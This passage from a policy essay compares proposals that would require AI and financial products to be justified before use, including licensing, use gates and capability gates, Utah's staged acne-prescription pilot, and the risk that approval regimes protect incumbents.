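Several writers want whole classes of products or capabilities to require justification by default. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its developer justifies it. Omarova's licence for complex financial products and Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2012) are proposals from finance. In *Asymmetry by Design*, the policy institute IAPS proposes differential access, which would give defenders powerful AI security tools earlier or more fully than everyone else.

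| Proposal | Who must justify | What they must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malgieri and Pasquale | The developer of a high-risk AI system | Security, accuracy, fairness, a legitimate purpose and a way to correct errors | A licensing agency |
| Omarova | A financial institution with a complex new product | Economic purpose, ability to manage the risks, acceptable effects on the financial system | A financial product approval commission |
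| Posner and Weyl | A firm that invents a financial product | That people will probably use it more for insurance than for gambling | An agency modelled on the FDA |
| IAPS | A defender who wants a restricted capability | That it can be trusted and has a defensive use | The AI developer |

Malgieri and Pasquale would change the AI Act so that a firm selling software that ranks job applicants would first have to convince an agency that the software did not discriminate and that its use was appropriate. At present, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to find out that the employer used AI and then file a complaint. The developer can test its software on thousands of applications, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof. But a developer can never prove that a system is free of every kind of unfairness, so the agency would have to specify which tests were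 enough, which the CFTC failed to do for football contracts.

Omarova gives a similar reason for putting the burden on banks. They know the most about their products and have the strongest incentive to keep that knowledge to themselves. Her proposal would not ban any financial activity, but it would stop banks from selling products they won't explain. She calls it "an intellectual experiment" that may be politically untenable until another crisis. Her reason applies equally to AI companies, which can test unreleased models that nobody else has seen.

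Posner and Weyl propose a more precise rule, which would adapt the insurable interest rule from life insurance into a forecast about a product's whole market. A new derivative would normally pass if analysts expected 70% of its trading to be insurance against existing risks, but would fail if that share were 2%, as in the hypothetical Super Bowl market. This is close to the predominant use test that Senator Feinstein described in 2010.

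The rule works badly for dangerous AI capabilities. Suppose 9,900 of a hacking model's 10,000 users are honest. The model passes easily because 99% of its use is legitimate. But if each honest user gains $1,000 and each of the other 100 causes $1 million of damage, the benefits total $9.9 million and the damage totals $100 million. Speculation can dominate a market, but AI misuse is likely to be rare and occasionally terrible. An agency would therefore have to weigh uses by their consequences instead of counting them.

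IAPS suggests that developers promote wide access to low-risk security capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except trusted defenders. It does not propose a general licence. The OpenAI and Anthropic programmes resemble the managed part of this scheme. The IAPS proposal is the easiest of the four to adopt because no legislature has to act, but a company that sells the capability again decides who gets it.

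### A model with no single purpose

All four proposals depend on judging a purpose, but a general-purpose model has thousands of them. A list of good uses does not show what the next user intends, but refusing to approve the model because somebody might use it to write malware would also deny it to students and cancer researchers.

One reply is to require justification for a particular use of a model rather than for the model itself. Nolla's software might run on a model that can also write poetry, but that wouldn't matter in Utah, which allows only a short list of acne treatments. Similarly, an EU judge decides whether police may use facial recognition to search for a particular girl at two stations, not whether the technology is legitimate in general. Both requirements work because somebody has already narrowed down the use to be judged.

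A single product can have several uses that fall under different rules. The MLex article discusses what would happen if OpenAI banned CV screening on ChatGPT but allowed it for a few large clients. It would be more sensible to treat the clients' version as a separate system with its own intended purpose than to treat all of ChatGPT as high-risk, which would burden millions of people who never screen a CV. The article also considers this argument. OpenAI would then have to keep the two versions separate in practice, for example by enabling CV ranking only on the clients' accounts.

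Another advantage of use gates is that they still apply when anyone can download a model. A hospital that wants to prescribe drugs with an open-weight model operates openly, keeps patient records and can lose its licence, so the state can demand a justification from it even though nobody controls the model. But a use gate does nothing to stop a ransomware gang, which won't ask for permission.

To make misuse harder for the gang, the developer or the government has to restrict who can use the capability. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this on their own servers by letting only approved testers use their models to write exploits. Removing the capability from the model is harder, as Moonshot found when it tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

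These replies meet the objection for different groups. A use gate suits hospitals, employers and police forces, which operate openly and have something to lose. A capability gate is for people who would never apply to a regulator, such as criminals, whom a use gate alone would miss. But a law that relied only on a capability gate would let an employer rank applicants unfairly with an ordinary chatbot, since that takes no dangerous capability.

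A third reply is the EU's presumption about broadly applicable systems, under which a maker can either describe its product narrowly or accept the duties that come with the riskiest foreseeable uses. This prevents companies from advertising a product for every use without taking responsibility for any of them. But it doesn't settle whether any of those uses is justified, and it depends on the maker's documents, so it is weaker than requiring people to justify their uses in advance.

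### Uses that nobody foresaw

Exchanges complained in 1974 that nobody could predict the uses of a new futures contract, and AI developers have a better case for the same complaint. A futures contract has a fixed subject and payment formula, whereas people find new uses for a language model after its release, sometimes within days. Agencies would find it very hard to list all those uses in advance.

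If people must ask before starting a new use, the agency does not have to foresee every use, but the requirement also delays good ideas. Nolla's medical adviser thinks that similar software could one day help with urinary tract infections and influenza. If each new condition needed the same first two stages as acne, it would take at least 12 weeks to reach sampled review, and four conditions in succession would take at least 48. The company could run the trials in parallel, but testing a medical assistant for hundreds of conditions would require a great many physicians.

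That delay is acceptable for prescriptions, where a mistake can injure a patient, but unreasonable for meeting summaries. Malgieri and Pasquale therefore limit their proposal to high-risk AI, which means someone must keep the list of high-risk uses up to date. The European Commission must review the EU's list every year and can add uses without a completely new law. An annual review is reasonably fast for legislation, but slow compared with how quickly AI changes.

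Staged permission is the best answer to the difficulty of predicting how an AI system will perform, because regulators can observe some of its performance before allowing wider use. Utah could let the software treat 100 patients without first predicting how it would perform with 5,000. The state can decline to loosen its restrictions further after the first stage, and the regulatory relief expires after a year unless the state extends it.

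The method fails when a single early misuse could be catastrophic. A bad acne prescription harms one person, who can stop using the cream. But if a model gives one of its first 100 users workable help with a biological weapon, the developer learns of the danger from the trial too late. For capabilities like that, the gatekeeper has to rely on tests before release, very small groups of users or a ban, even though this will block some good uses it did not foresee.

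### Approval as protection for incumbents

Approval costs money, and a large company can spread the cost over more customers. If an application costs $500,000, a developer with a million customers pays 50 cents per customer, while one with 10,000 pays $50. Large companies also have lawyers who know the rules, and the companies may help write the next version. A demanding approval system for AI could therefore reduce competition even if the agency treated every application fairly.

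The AI Act favours existing products more directly. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A newcomer with an identical product would have to meet all the requirements. Sparing companies an expensive redesign is reasonable, but the exemption also rewards them for selling early and changing little. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

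The MLex article describes a possible benefit for competition. Customers may start to choose models partly by which uses the makers allow, so a small company that accepted the duties for recruitment could win business from a larger rival that excluded that use. The small company would have to be able to afford compliance. The fixed cost would be much lower if agencies accepted the same test results for similar products and standards bodies finished their work on time.

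Utah's pilot complicates the objection because the medical licensing rules it relaxed already shielded physicians from cheaper competition, as well as keeping untrained people from treating patients. The state's purpose-specific agreement let the startup Nolla enter a market that the ordinary rules had closed to it, offering acne prescriptions through an app that costs $4.99 a month.

The next startup has to negotiate its own agreement. By then Nolla will have a year of patient data and experience with the regulator, which a rival may lack. Utah could reduce this advantage by publishing the results and the conditions Nolla had to meet, so that a competitor with a similar acne app could apply on the same terms. Nolla cannot advertise the permission as an endorsement from the state.
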